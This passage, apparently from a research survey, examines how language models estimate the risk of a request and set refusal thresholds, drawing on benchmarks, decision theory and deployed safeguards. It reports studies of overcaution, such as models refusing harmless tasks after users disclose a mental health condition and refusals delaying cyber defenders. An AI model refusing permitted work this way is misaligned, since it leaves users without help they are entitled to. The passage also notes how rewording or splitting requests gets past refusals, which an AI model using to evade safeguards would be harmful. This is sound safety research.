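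The scales are also a problem because severity 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as severity 2, so multiplying by the level has no clear meaning. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) avoids this by combining an estimated success rate with historical casualty figures to give a result in casualties. Readers can compare that result with a familiar number, such as the 18.86 casualties per incident that the paper cites for guns. However, the result is only as reliable as the success rate, which the researchers predicted rather than observed.

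Chen and colleagues also tested whether Llama-3.2-3B represents cost internally. They trained a probe to distinguish safe requests taken from real chats, labelled "comply", from jailbreaks taken from benchmarks, labelled "refuse". They then applied it to requests at each level of severity and cost. At the last layer, the probe classed only about 10% of requests at severity 1 as "refuse", compared with about 80% at levels 3 and 5. The share showed no steady trend with cost. It was just over 60% at level 1, a little over 40% at levels 2 and 3, and about 80% at level 5.

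The paper concludes that the model has no distinguishable internal representation of cost. The experiment doesn't show this, because the probe learned to detect refusal. A model could represent cost in a different direction, one that doesn't affect whether it refuses. Testing that would require a probe trained on cost labels. As with other probes, the training data are also a concern, because requests from chats and from benchmarks differ in style as well as in danger.

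### The same question in different circumstances

Several benchmarks keep a question or task fixed and change its context. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that context strongly affected whether people considered it safe to answer a question. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark pairs each of 450 questions with one context that makes an answer safe and one that makes it unsafe. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, and seven language models agreed with the human majority on 78% to 89% of them. Sun and colleagues saw notable mismatches between human and model judgments in safe contexts, particularly for commercial models.

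The people in this study could assume the context was true. A deployed system receives that context as an unverified claim, so a model that is somewhat more cautious than those people isn't necessarily wrong.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varies the purpose of the request instead. It contains 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. The share of askers at risk, one of the three factors, rises from one version to the next, and a good model should become more careful as that share rises.

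The ambiguous versions were the hardest to handle. The researchers tested 20 models on five wordings of each. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the sets of five and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, the result depended on the wording. A language model graded the answers, and on ambiguous requests its severity scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. One human grader typically differed from the others by 0.56, so people also find these cases hard to judge.

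Harm can also depend on who asks even when nobody has bad intentions. In *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less and exercise more suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

To measure how a user's vulnerability affects the safety of an answer, the researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once for each type of user. The average score was about 5 without a profile, slightly higher for low-vulnerability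 users, and about 3 for high-vulnerability users. A judge model given no information about the user seems to score answers as if for an average person, so it misses the danger to the people most likely to be harmed.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the models could adapt their answers. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to nearly 4, still a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. Using facts that users said they would mention, rather than facts that professionals considered important, made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because the two lists of five shared about four facts.

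The researchers didn't check o3's scores against those of experts. A profile full of misfortunes might lower a judge's score even where it is irrelevant to the advice. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes a way to test for this kind of error, which is to add background information that should not change the correct label and count how often the judge's label changes anyway. o3's scores are also based on the assumption that the user acts on the advice, so they don't include the chance that the answer changes the outcome.

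Personal details helped more in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025). Wu, Sun and colleagues wrote 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive subjects, and gave six models the user's question either alone or with details such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm. The details raised the average safety rating from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. But the rating also rewards empathy and fit with the user's circumstances, which are hard to achieve without those details, so only part of the increase reflects less danger.

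### Harm spread over several requests

A person can also assemble something harmful from answers that are each harmless. Li and colleagues allow for this within a single answer by rating how hard its facts would be to combine, since facts that are individually public can be dangerous together. When the facts are spread across several answers and a judge reads them one at a time, every query risk may be close to 0. Adding up these risks or sampling more answers to each request will not reveal the danger, because the harm comes from combining the answers.

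The sequence of requests can still be informative. Suppose each of seven questions is twice as common among askers at risk as among others. One question raises the share at risk only from 0.5% to 1%, which is too little to act on. If the questions are independent evidence, all seven raise it to 39%.

That condition often fails. A nursing student preparing for an exam might well ask all seven questions, because they belong to the same chapter. Once someone has asked the first three, the other four may add almost no information, and a forecast that kept doubling the odds would end up far too high. A developer can reduce this error by estimating how common whole sequences are, but there are far more possible sequences than questions, so there is far less data on each.

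*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a related problem, using conversations that include images. In some conversations a harmful purpose emerges gradually, and in others the same scene serves either an innocent or an exploitative goal. The benchmark pairs safe and unsafe dialogues, so a model can't score well just by treating long conversations as more likely to be harmful.

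The system can read every earlier turn within a conversation. To connect requests from different days, it has to keep a record of what each user asked, and most users would want it to record as little as possible.

### Accuracy, privacy and unequal treatment

More personal information doesn't always improve a forecast of harm. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how stored details about a user can lead a model to interpret a harmful request as legitimate. Such details can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

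In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested this with 176 tasks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out work in several steps. Each task had a harmful version and a benign one. Yildirim gave the models each task alone, with a short biography that mentioned an ordinary job and hobbies, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table shows the share of tasks that two Anthropic models refused.

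| Model | Version of the task | Task alone | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Benign | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| | Harmful | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benign | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| | Harmful | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

With the extra sentence, Opus 4.5 refused 14 more benign tasks but only one more harmful task. Haiku 4.5 refused eight more benign tasks and three more harmful ones. These models already refused nearly all the harmful tasks, so there was little room to improve safety. Other models had more room, such as DeepSeek 3.2, which refused 56.8% of harmful tasks with the biography and 61.9% with the disclosure.

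The effects of the disclosure were modest, and many were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yildirim doesn't claim that stigma explains them, since a safety filter might just be reacting to the words. In a smaller test with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. Still, people who mention a mental health condition may get less help with harmless work, and even a biography that mentions hobbies but no condition can reduce the help they get.

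Whether this is justified depends on the task. A history of self-harm is clearly relevant to a question about dangerous medicines, and ignoring it would treat a person at risk like everyone else, but it is irrelevant to most office work. Even where a disclosure is relevant, refusal affects many people who were never in danger. If the disclosure raised the share at risk from 0.5% to 2%, refusing everyone who made it would turn away 49 people who were not at risk for each one who was. People would also learn to withhold such facts, and the forecast would lose its most useful evidence.

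The same distinction helps with privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that using personal information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting where it was shared. A person who describes their despair and then asks about medicines can expect the model to connect the two, but would not expect a stored note about their despair to affect a request for spreadsheet help six months later. This standard strongly supports using earlier messages in the same conversation but gives little support to permanent risk profiles, even though they might make forecasts more accurate on average.

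A system can also ask users for relevant personal details. Wu and colleagues built one that chooses which details to ask about and stops when it has enough. It asked 2.7 questions on average and improved safety ratings by up to 31.6%, so it achieved much of the benefit of a full profile with a few facts the user chose to give. This works for people who want good advice, but someone who intends harm can lie when answering the questions.

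If a model misreads the context, changing its answer also harms the user less than refusing would. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, some answers to ambiguous requests turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. The grader marked 19% of these unsafe, compared with 58% of answers that stayed on the original subject but kept to generalities. The models chose which approach to take, so part of the gap may come from differences between the requests.

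## How a forecast should set the refusal threshold

After a system estimates the probability that a request leads to harm, it still has to decide whether to answer. A refusal threshold of 1% or 50% can be sensible, depending on how bad it is to answer a harmful request compared with refusing a harmless one.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that answering a request leads to harm. Let H be the cost of answering a request that does lead to harm, and B the benefit lost by refusing one that doesn't. Answering has an expected cost of pH and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, so refusing is better when

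pH > (1 − p)B

Solving for p gives

p > B / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a false refusal, it is 10%. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so a developer doesn't have to put an absolute value on either.

The formula comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to decide on a treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic*, credit it to two articles by Pauker and Kassirer, from 1975 and 1980. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the original version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with the letters swapped.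 Refusal corresponds to treatment, so the medical B is the H used here.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a similar rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify a doubtful case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) restates the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for declining, with c less than 0.5, the system should choose a label only when that label's probability is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it would label a request harmful if the probability of harm is above 80%, label it harmless if the probability is below 20%, and decline to label it in between. "Rejection" here means leaving a case undecided, which is closer to sending a request to a person than to refusing it.

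Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the two-action threshold for classifiers in general and showed that it can differ from case to case. In one example, a bank must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. By the formula, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above 15%, but a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%. A language model's developer likewise needs a lower threshold for requests that could do more damage.

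### Thresholds for mild and grave harms

The next table applies the formula to three levels of harm. At the threshold, the odds of harm are B to H, so the system refuses H/B harmless requests for each harmful one. The last column uses the earlier 3/n rule to give the number of harmless cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a risk is below the threshold.

| Cost of a harmful answer | Refusal threshold | Harmless requests refused per harmful one, at the threshold | Harm-free cases needed |
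|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × B | 9.1% | 10 | 33 |
| 1,000 × B | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 × B | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 3 million |

The third column describes only the requests right at the threshold. Most refused requests may be riskier, which would make the overall ratio of harmless to harmful refusals lower. For example, a system with a threshold of 0.1% might refuse 100 requests with a 50% risk and 10,000 with a risk just above 0.1%. The first group contains about 50 harmful requests and the second about 10. Overall, the system refuses about 167 harmless requests per harmful one, far fewer than the 1,000 at the threshold. But a developer deciding whether to raise the threshold should consider only the second group, where nearly 10,000 people lose an answer to prevent about 10 harms.

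The rule is hardest to use in the bottom row. The gravest harms require thresholds near one in a million, and no guard model or probe discussed earlier has been shown to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 10,000. Wrongly answering is also far worse there than wrongly refusing. If H is a million times B, answering a request whose true risk is one in 1,000 has an expected harm of 1,000B, while refusing a request with no risk forgoes only B.

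This asymmetry affects what a system should do when the probability itself is uncertain. Expected harm is proportional to p, so the system should use the average over the values p might have. If a developer is 99% sure that a request's risk is one in ten million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in 1,000, the average is about one in 100,000. That is ten times the threshold, so the system should refuse, even though the developer is almost certain that the risk is below the threshold. The decision depends almost entirely on the 1% estimate, which is probably a guess. If the same doubt applies to every question about a subject, the system will refuse them all.

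For milder harms, a forecast doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that it only has to put a request's risk on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 9%, risks of 30% and 60% lead to the same decision. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme, and recommends finding the best cut-off by experiment. A developer could label live requests at each score and set the cut-off at the score where harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by H to B. Finding ten harmful requests takes about 110 labels near a threshold of 9%, but about ten million near a threshold of one in a million.

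*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. This is a reason to test requests on each subject and set a separate threshold for each, since a guard's probabilities may be overconfident for violence and underconfident for fraud.

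Ordinary measures of calibration may not show whether a forecast is good enough to act on. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested this for factual errors, where a model chooses between answering and abstaining. In their scoring system, a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least t. They average the result over all values of t. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and scored −5.06, so acting on its stated confidence was worse than always abstaining, which would have scored 0. The researchers also show that two models with the same expected calibration error can have very different scores, because a few very confident mistakes are enough to lower a model's score sharply.

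### Which probability the rule needs

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, a medical paper, points out that if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, the threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is. The base rate doesn't appear in B/(B + H) because a calibrated p already includes it. If the forecast is poorly calibrated, the best threshold also depends on the base rate and on how many harmful and harmless cases fall above each score.

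Suppose a guard is calibrated on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, then used in a product where one in 1,000 is. If H is 99 times B, the threshold is a true risk of 1%. After the base-rate correction (which Elkan also proves), that corresponds to a raw score of 0.91. A developer who instead refused every request with a raw score above 0.01 would refuse some with a true risk of about one in 100,000. Among requests scoring near 0.01, the system would refuse about 99,000 harmless ones for each harmful one, when the developer had meant to tolerate at most 99.

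The derivation compares answering with refusing, so the forecast p must be the probability that answering would cause real-world harm that refusing would prevent.

Using query risk instead of the probability of added harm can make a system refuse when it should answer, or answer when it should refuse. In the earlier medicines example, the invented figures gave a query risk of 40% but only a one-in-10,000 probability of added harm. If H is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 0.1%. A system that compared this threshold with query risk would turn away about 10,000 people to prevent one harm that is as bad as 1,000 refusals. Even a query risk of 100% would not justify refusing, because too few of the people asking are at risk. Among users whose earlier messages suggest despair, a query risk above about 7% would justify it, so no single cut-off on query risk is right for both groups. The system would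 also make the opposite error, letting through a wrong dose that the judge doesn't recognise.

Forecasters can also count the same factor twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this in medicine, where an outcome such as a blood clot can enter both the probability of disease and the value placed on treating it. A forecaster would make the same mistake here by lowering p because people could find the information elsewhere, then lowering H for the same reason. If an answer changes whether harm occurs in 5% of cases, applying the 5% twice makes the estimate of expected harm 20 times too low.

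B should be estimated as carefully as H. If one harmless asker in 2,000 in the medicines example would suffer an injury as bad as H without the answer, B is at least H/2,000, and the threshold can't be lower than about 0.05%. Thresholds near one in a million seem natural when people treat a false refusal as a minor annoyance, but they make sense only where the harm is enormous and the ordinary benefit of an answer is small.

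### More than two actions

A system can do more than answer or refuse. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor can also order a test, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. Testing is worthwhile only in between, where the result could change the decision.

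The same reasoning covers any number of actions. Each one leaves some share of the harm, loses some share of the benefit, and may have a fixed cost:

expected cost = p × (share of harm left) × H + (1 − p) × (share of benefit lost) × B + fixed cost

The system should choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The next table uses invented figures, with H set at 1,000 times B. It assumes that, when asked a question, half of harmful askers and 2% of harmless ones give an answer that makes the system refuse, and that a human reviewer is always right.

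| Action | Harm left | Benefit lost | Fixed cost | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 100% | 0% | 0 | below 0.014% |
| Ask a question first | 50% | 2% | 0.05 × B | 0.014% to 0.057% |
| Answer in part | 10% | 30% | 0 | 0.057% to 0.20% |
| Send to a human | 0% | 0% | 0.5 × B | 0.20% to 50% |
| Refuse | 0% | 100% | 0 | above 50% |

With only two actions, the system would refuse every request with more than a 0.1% chance of causing harm. With five, it starts taking precautions at about a seventh of that risk but refuses outright only above 50%. Much of this difference depends on having a human reviewer. Without one, a partial answer is best up to 0.7%, and refusal is best above that.

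The number of reviewers limits how many requests people can review. If a service receives a billion requests a day and one in 1,000 falls in the range for review, reviewers would have to read a million a day. Longer queues would delay answers and increase the fixed loss from each review, which narrows the range. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the loss from handing over a case has to lie between the loss from a correct decision and the loss from a mistake. In this example, review is never worthwhile if it is as bad as a false refusal.

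Partial answers are useful only if they remove more harm than benefit, which depends on the subject. A general explanation of how a type of fraud works may help potential victims a good deal and fraudsters very little. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) uses 150 requests that three cybersecurity experts selected and all agreed on, including 50 that were ambiguous because the user's authority or target was unclear. The paper treats both limited help and refusal as plausible responses to those 50, so even expert agreement doesn't determine a single correct action.

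In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system with two thresholds and three actions. The model first writes a response, and fixed rules or a probe then give the request a score. If the score is above the higher threshold but the model has answered, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. If the score is below the lower threshold but the model has refused, the system prompts it to try again. Otherwise, the system keeps the response. Chang and colleagues found that replacing an answer is more dependable than retrying a refusal, because a system can always impose a refusal but can't be sure that a second attempt will produce a useful answer. Their method also needs a complete first response, so it can't save computation the way a forecast made before generation can.

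### Objections to weighing expected costs

Any system that answers some risky requests and refuses others arguably implies a ratio between the harm of a death and the harm of a refused homework question, even if nobody has written it down and many people doubt that the two can be measured on the same scale. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* suggests asking people for the ratio directly, as the number of false alarms they would accept to find one true case. If finding one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, the threshold for surgery is 1/17, or about 6%. A more cautious person might choose 1%. If people disagree, a developer can use a range. When estimates of H/B run from 100 to 10,000, the threshold lies between 0.01% and 1%, and the disagreement affects only requests whose estimated probability of harm falls in that range.

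This reply works less well for language models than for medicine. A patient who risks an unnecessary operation to avoid missing a cancer bears the harm of either mistake. When a model answers a dangerous request, the user gets the benefit and a stranger may suffer the harm. Strangers haven't agreed to any ratio, and asking users how many false refusals they would tolerate leaves strangers out. The formula doesn't specify whose values should determine H and B.

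Others hold that some acts are wrong at any probability, such as helping to build a weapon that could kill thousands. Taken literally, this sets the threshold at 0, and the system could never answer anything because no request has a probability of exactly 0. A more workable version prohibits certain content, such as instructions for building such a weapon. Because the prohibition applies whoever asks and for whatever reason, query risk becomes the right quantity to forecast, provided that the judge looks for exactly the prohibited content. But the forecast is still uncertain, so the developer still has to choose a cut-off by weighing missed cases against false refusals.

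A fixed limit on probability can also allow requests whose combined risk exceeds it. If the limit is one in a million, a system may answer two requests with a risk of 0.6 in a million each, although answering both carries a risk of 1.2 in a million. Expected costs avoid this problem because they add up consistently, but the totals can be disturbing. Suppose a system receives a billion requests a day, each with a risk of one in two million, and H is a million times B. Every request is below the threshold, so the system answers them all, and about 500 lead to grave harm each day. Someone who finds this unacceptable can consistently reply that H must be more than two million times B, which would lower the threshold enough to refuse these requests. A limit on total expected harm works in much the same way, since the way to meet it that sacrifices the least benefit is to lower the threshold until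 the total is small enough.

Simply adding up expected harms fails when the harms are connected. Society may be able to cope with a thousand separate injuries but not with one disaster that has a thousand victims, even if the expected number of victims is the same. An error in the forecast can also affect millions of similar requests at once. When harm is spread over several requests, there is no single risky request for the rule to act on. In these cases the developer has to assess conversations, users or the whole deployment as well as individual requests.

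Finally, the derivation assumes that a refusal ends the matter, but people often reword a request and try again. If a system refuses 90% of the wordings of a harmful request and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten wordings has a 65% chance of getting an answer. Refusing then prevents only 35% of the harm from such people. Felder and Mayrhofer extended the medical threshold to treatments that sometimes fail, and the same idea applies here. If refusal prevents a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes

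B / (B + eH)

If H is 1,000 times B and e is 35%, the refusal threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.28%. An unreliable refusal is worth less, so only a higher risk justifies it.

Retrying is also evidence about the person. If 80% of harmful askers try again after a refusal but only 20% of harmless ones do, a second attempt multiplies the odds of harm by four, raising a risk of 0.1% to about 0.4%. That is above the new threshold, so the system should refuse again. But 249 of every 250 people it turns away will be harmless, and many of them will have reworded the request only because the first refusal was a mistake.

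### Weighing attack and defence in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a hard test for any refusal rule because defenders and attackers often need the same help. In February 2026, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to weigh the two. They found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for identical actions, because the introductions differed. Their framework therefore ignores what users say about their purpose. Experts rate the technical content of each request on five scales:

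- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out, from almost none to nearly all of it.
- Offensive risk is how much damage the attack could do, from negligible to catastrophic.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise the answer would demonstrate, from a novice's to that of someone with ten or more years' experience.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve security.
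- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders would make such a request.

Two requests in the paper ask how to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a network device. Three established classifications of attack techniques put them in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, less complex and much more common in legitimate work. A policy could therefore allow the Windows request and refuse the other.

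The framework doesn't set a threshold. Linder and colleagues give three example policies, written as decision trees, and leave the choice to each organisation. The strictest uses only two scales, and allows a request if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. A model following this policy would refuse a request to review and strengthen the settings that direct a company's web and email traffic, which the other two policies would allow. Linder and colleagues describe the strictest policy as certain to be too restrictive.

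Offensive risk corresponds to H in the formula, and defensive benefit to B. Contribution and complexity help to estimate how much the answer adds to an attacker's chance of success. The framework lacks an estimate of what share of the people making the request are attackers. It rates offensive risk as if the user were hostile, and uses legitimate frequency only as a weak sign of whether they are. A request that defenders make often isn't necessarily safe, because attackers may make it often too. Linder and colleagues suggest that the ratio of the two frequencies may matter more, but leave it for later work.

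The framework also counts benefits across all users but harms one answer at a time, on the grounds that a few capable attackers do most of the damage. This can bias the comparison. If defenders and attackers both start making a request ten times as often, total benefit and total harm both rise tenfold and the right decision stays the same, but the framework would count only the increase in benefit. Elkan's advice to measure every gain and loss from the same baseline applies here.

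The ratings depend on expert judgement, and the experts sometimes disagreed. Linder and colleagues have no automatic way to produce the ratings. They illustrate the policies with examples but don't measure what happens when a system follows one. They also acknowledge that rating requests separately misses attacks split into many small steps, as in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Their suggestions include giving partial answers, allowing wider access for users who verify their identity, and distinguishing between giving advice and carrying out an action.

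*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what an answer adds. Its benchmark has 430 tasks about known software flaws. In each, a model must explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. Experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning that less work would remain before someone could misuse it. Like Linder and colleagues, Saebo and colleagues don't impose one correct threshold, but their main analysis treats levels 1 and 2 as safe. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration was safe by that standard.

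To check the scale, the researchers asked two AI models to build working attacks with and without a finished demonstration.

| Model | Level of demonstration | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| | 4 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 3 | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| | 4 | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

A level 4 demonstration raised DeepSeek's success rate by 41 percentage points, compared with 13 at level 3. MiMo gained less at level 4 (19 points) than at level 3 (29 points), because it already succeeded at most of the level 4 tasks on its own. The added harm therefore depends on what the attacker can already do, even when the request and the answer are the same. The demonstrations also saved both models a lot of computation at both levels, which matters to an attacker too.

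Five of the seven closed models in the benchmark refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Of these five, the model that refused the most safe requests turned down more than twice as many as the one that refused the fewest, without preventing any more risky answers on this test. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

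False refusals in cybersecurity can leave real attacks unanswered. Saebo and colleagues write that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Hugging Face tried to respond, leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. An attacker could make the same switch, and the refusals would then delay defenders while preventing very little harm.

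## Thresholds in deployed systems and what can be guaranteed

Developers publish the reasoning behind their refusal thresholds more often than the numbers.

### Instructions to the model

In the January 2026 text of Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best across the whole group. They write that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to hurt others. Claude can do other tasks even if most senders have bad intentions, because the potential harm is small or the benefit is large.

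Under the threshold formula, declining a request when the probability of harm is one in a million implies that a harmful answer is about a million times as bad as a false refusal. The figures are only examples, and Claude has to apply them by judgement because no guard or probe has been shown to distinguish between risks this small.

OpenAI's earlier safety training taught a model to assess the request and then either comply or refuse. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company switched to the safe completions that its *Model Spec* mentions. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that an answer that breaks the safety policy loses reward according to how serious the violation is, while an answer that follows the policy earns more reward the more helpful it is. The model can then explain a dangerous process in general terms and leave out the details a person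 would need to carry it out.

OpenAI reports that this made its models both safer and more helpful, with the largest safety gains on requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe. The threshold now applies to the content of the answer. A guard that reads only requests will overestimate the risk from such a model, because many requests that look dangerous will get a safe partial answer.

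### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, by running separate classifiers alongside the model. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, people using its apps see a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who call the model from their own software instead get a block and a reason by default, but they can turn on the switch to Opus 4.8.

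Rerouting justifies a lower threshold than refusal because harmless users lose less from it. Suppose a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, and the weaker model removes 80% of the harm but only 10% of the benefit. Refusing is better than answering in full when the risk is above one in 1,000, but rerouting is better than answering in full when the risk is above about one in 8,000. Refusing is better than rerouting only when the risk is above about one in 220.

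These figures depend on the weaker model being much less dangerous. That is plausible for advanced hacking, where the model's ability matters a lot. For the question about combining medicines, both models would give nearly the same list, so rerouting would remove almost none of the harm.

Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure doesn't measure how often a flag is correct. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the classifiers flagged 5% of sessions, at least 98% of the flagged sessions would be harmless.

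Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a set of requests that the company deliberately blocks even though it knows they are probably benign. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests.

The margin was widest in biology, where the first version blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. If both versions were tested on the same traffic, then two months later Anthropic was willing to let through at least 85% of the biology requests that the original classifier rerouted.

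The post doesn't report how often the new classifier misses harmful requests. It says only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold, which would also reduce false alarms.

False alarms also drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. By September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity.

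Some of this screening happens well after the request arrives. In one test, a model tried to exploit known software flaws over as many as 300 turns. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns. An outside testing company found that the classifiers responded to a task's wider pattern once enough of its pieces had appeared together. A forecast made before the first turn would have been based on much less information.

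### Published refusal rates

Anthropic also tests its models on single requests in seven languages. Some of the requests are harmful, and others only touch on sensitive subjects. The table combines the June system card with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which was released in September.

| Model | Setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
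| Fable 5 | Direct access, no added instructions | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| | Anthropic's own app | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Fable 5.1 | Direct access, no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| | Anthropic's own app | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The refusal rates look low for a product that flags up to 5% of sessions. Anthropic ran the Fable 5 tests with the classifiers and rerouting active, but a rerouted request still gets an answer, so it probably doesn't count as a refusal. It ran the Fable 5.1 tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. So neither set of rates measures how often the classifiers stop harmless work.

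The rates can still be used to weigh the benefits and harms of a change in instructions. The app's instructions raised Fable 5.1's rate of safe handling by 4.86 percentage points and its rate of false refusals by 0.34 points. If 1% of requests on these subjects are harmful, the instructions would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 false refusals in every 10,000 requests. They would be worthwhile if a harmful answer were more than seven times as bad as a false refusal.

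That calculation accepts the grades as given, but Anthropic grades strictly. Many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged the dangerous behaviour but included some procedural detail.

None of these documents gives the score at which a classifier triggers. Researchers do publish such thresholds, as Cai and colleagues did for their draft-model safeguard. A company has reasons to keep its threshold private, since attackers could use it to measure how close they were to getting through. The threshold would also mean little without evidence that the score is calibrated. Outsiders would learn more from published rates of missed harm and false alarms on a random sample of real traffic.

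### Conformal risk control

A developer may want a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Conformal risk control, a statistical method from a 2024 paper of the same name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, provides one without requiring the risk scores to be calibrated. Applied to refusals, it works as follows:

1. Collect n requests and record the risk score of each. Have the model answer all of them, and have a judge label the answers.
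2. For a possible threshold λ, give request i a loss Lᵢ(λ) of 1 if its score is no higher than λ and its answer is harmful. The loss is 0 if the answer is harmless or the system would have refused.
3. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable average loss. The expected loss on the next request is then at most α. Suppose a developer has 999 labelled requests and wants no more than 1% of requests to get a harmful answer.

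| Threshold | Harmful answers let through | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 1.6% |

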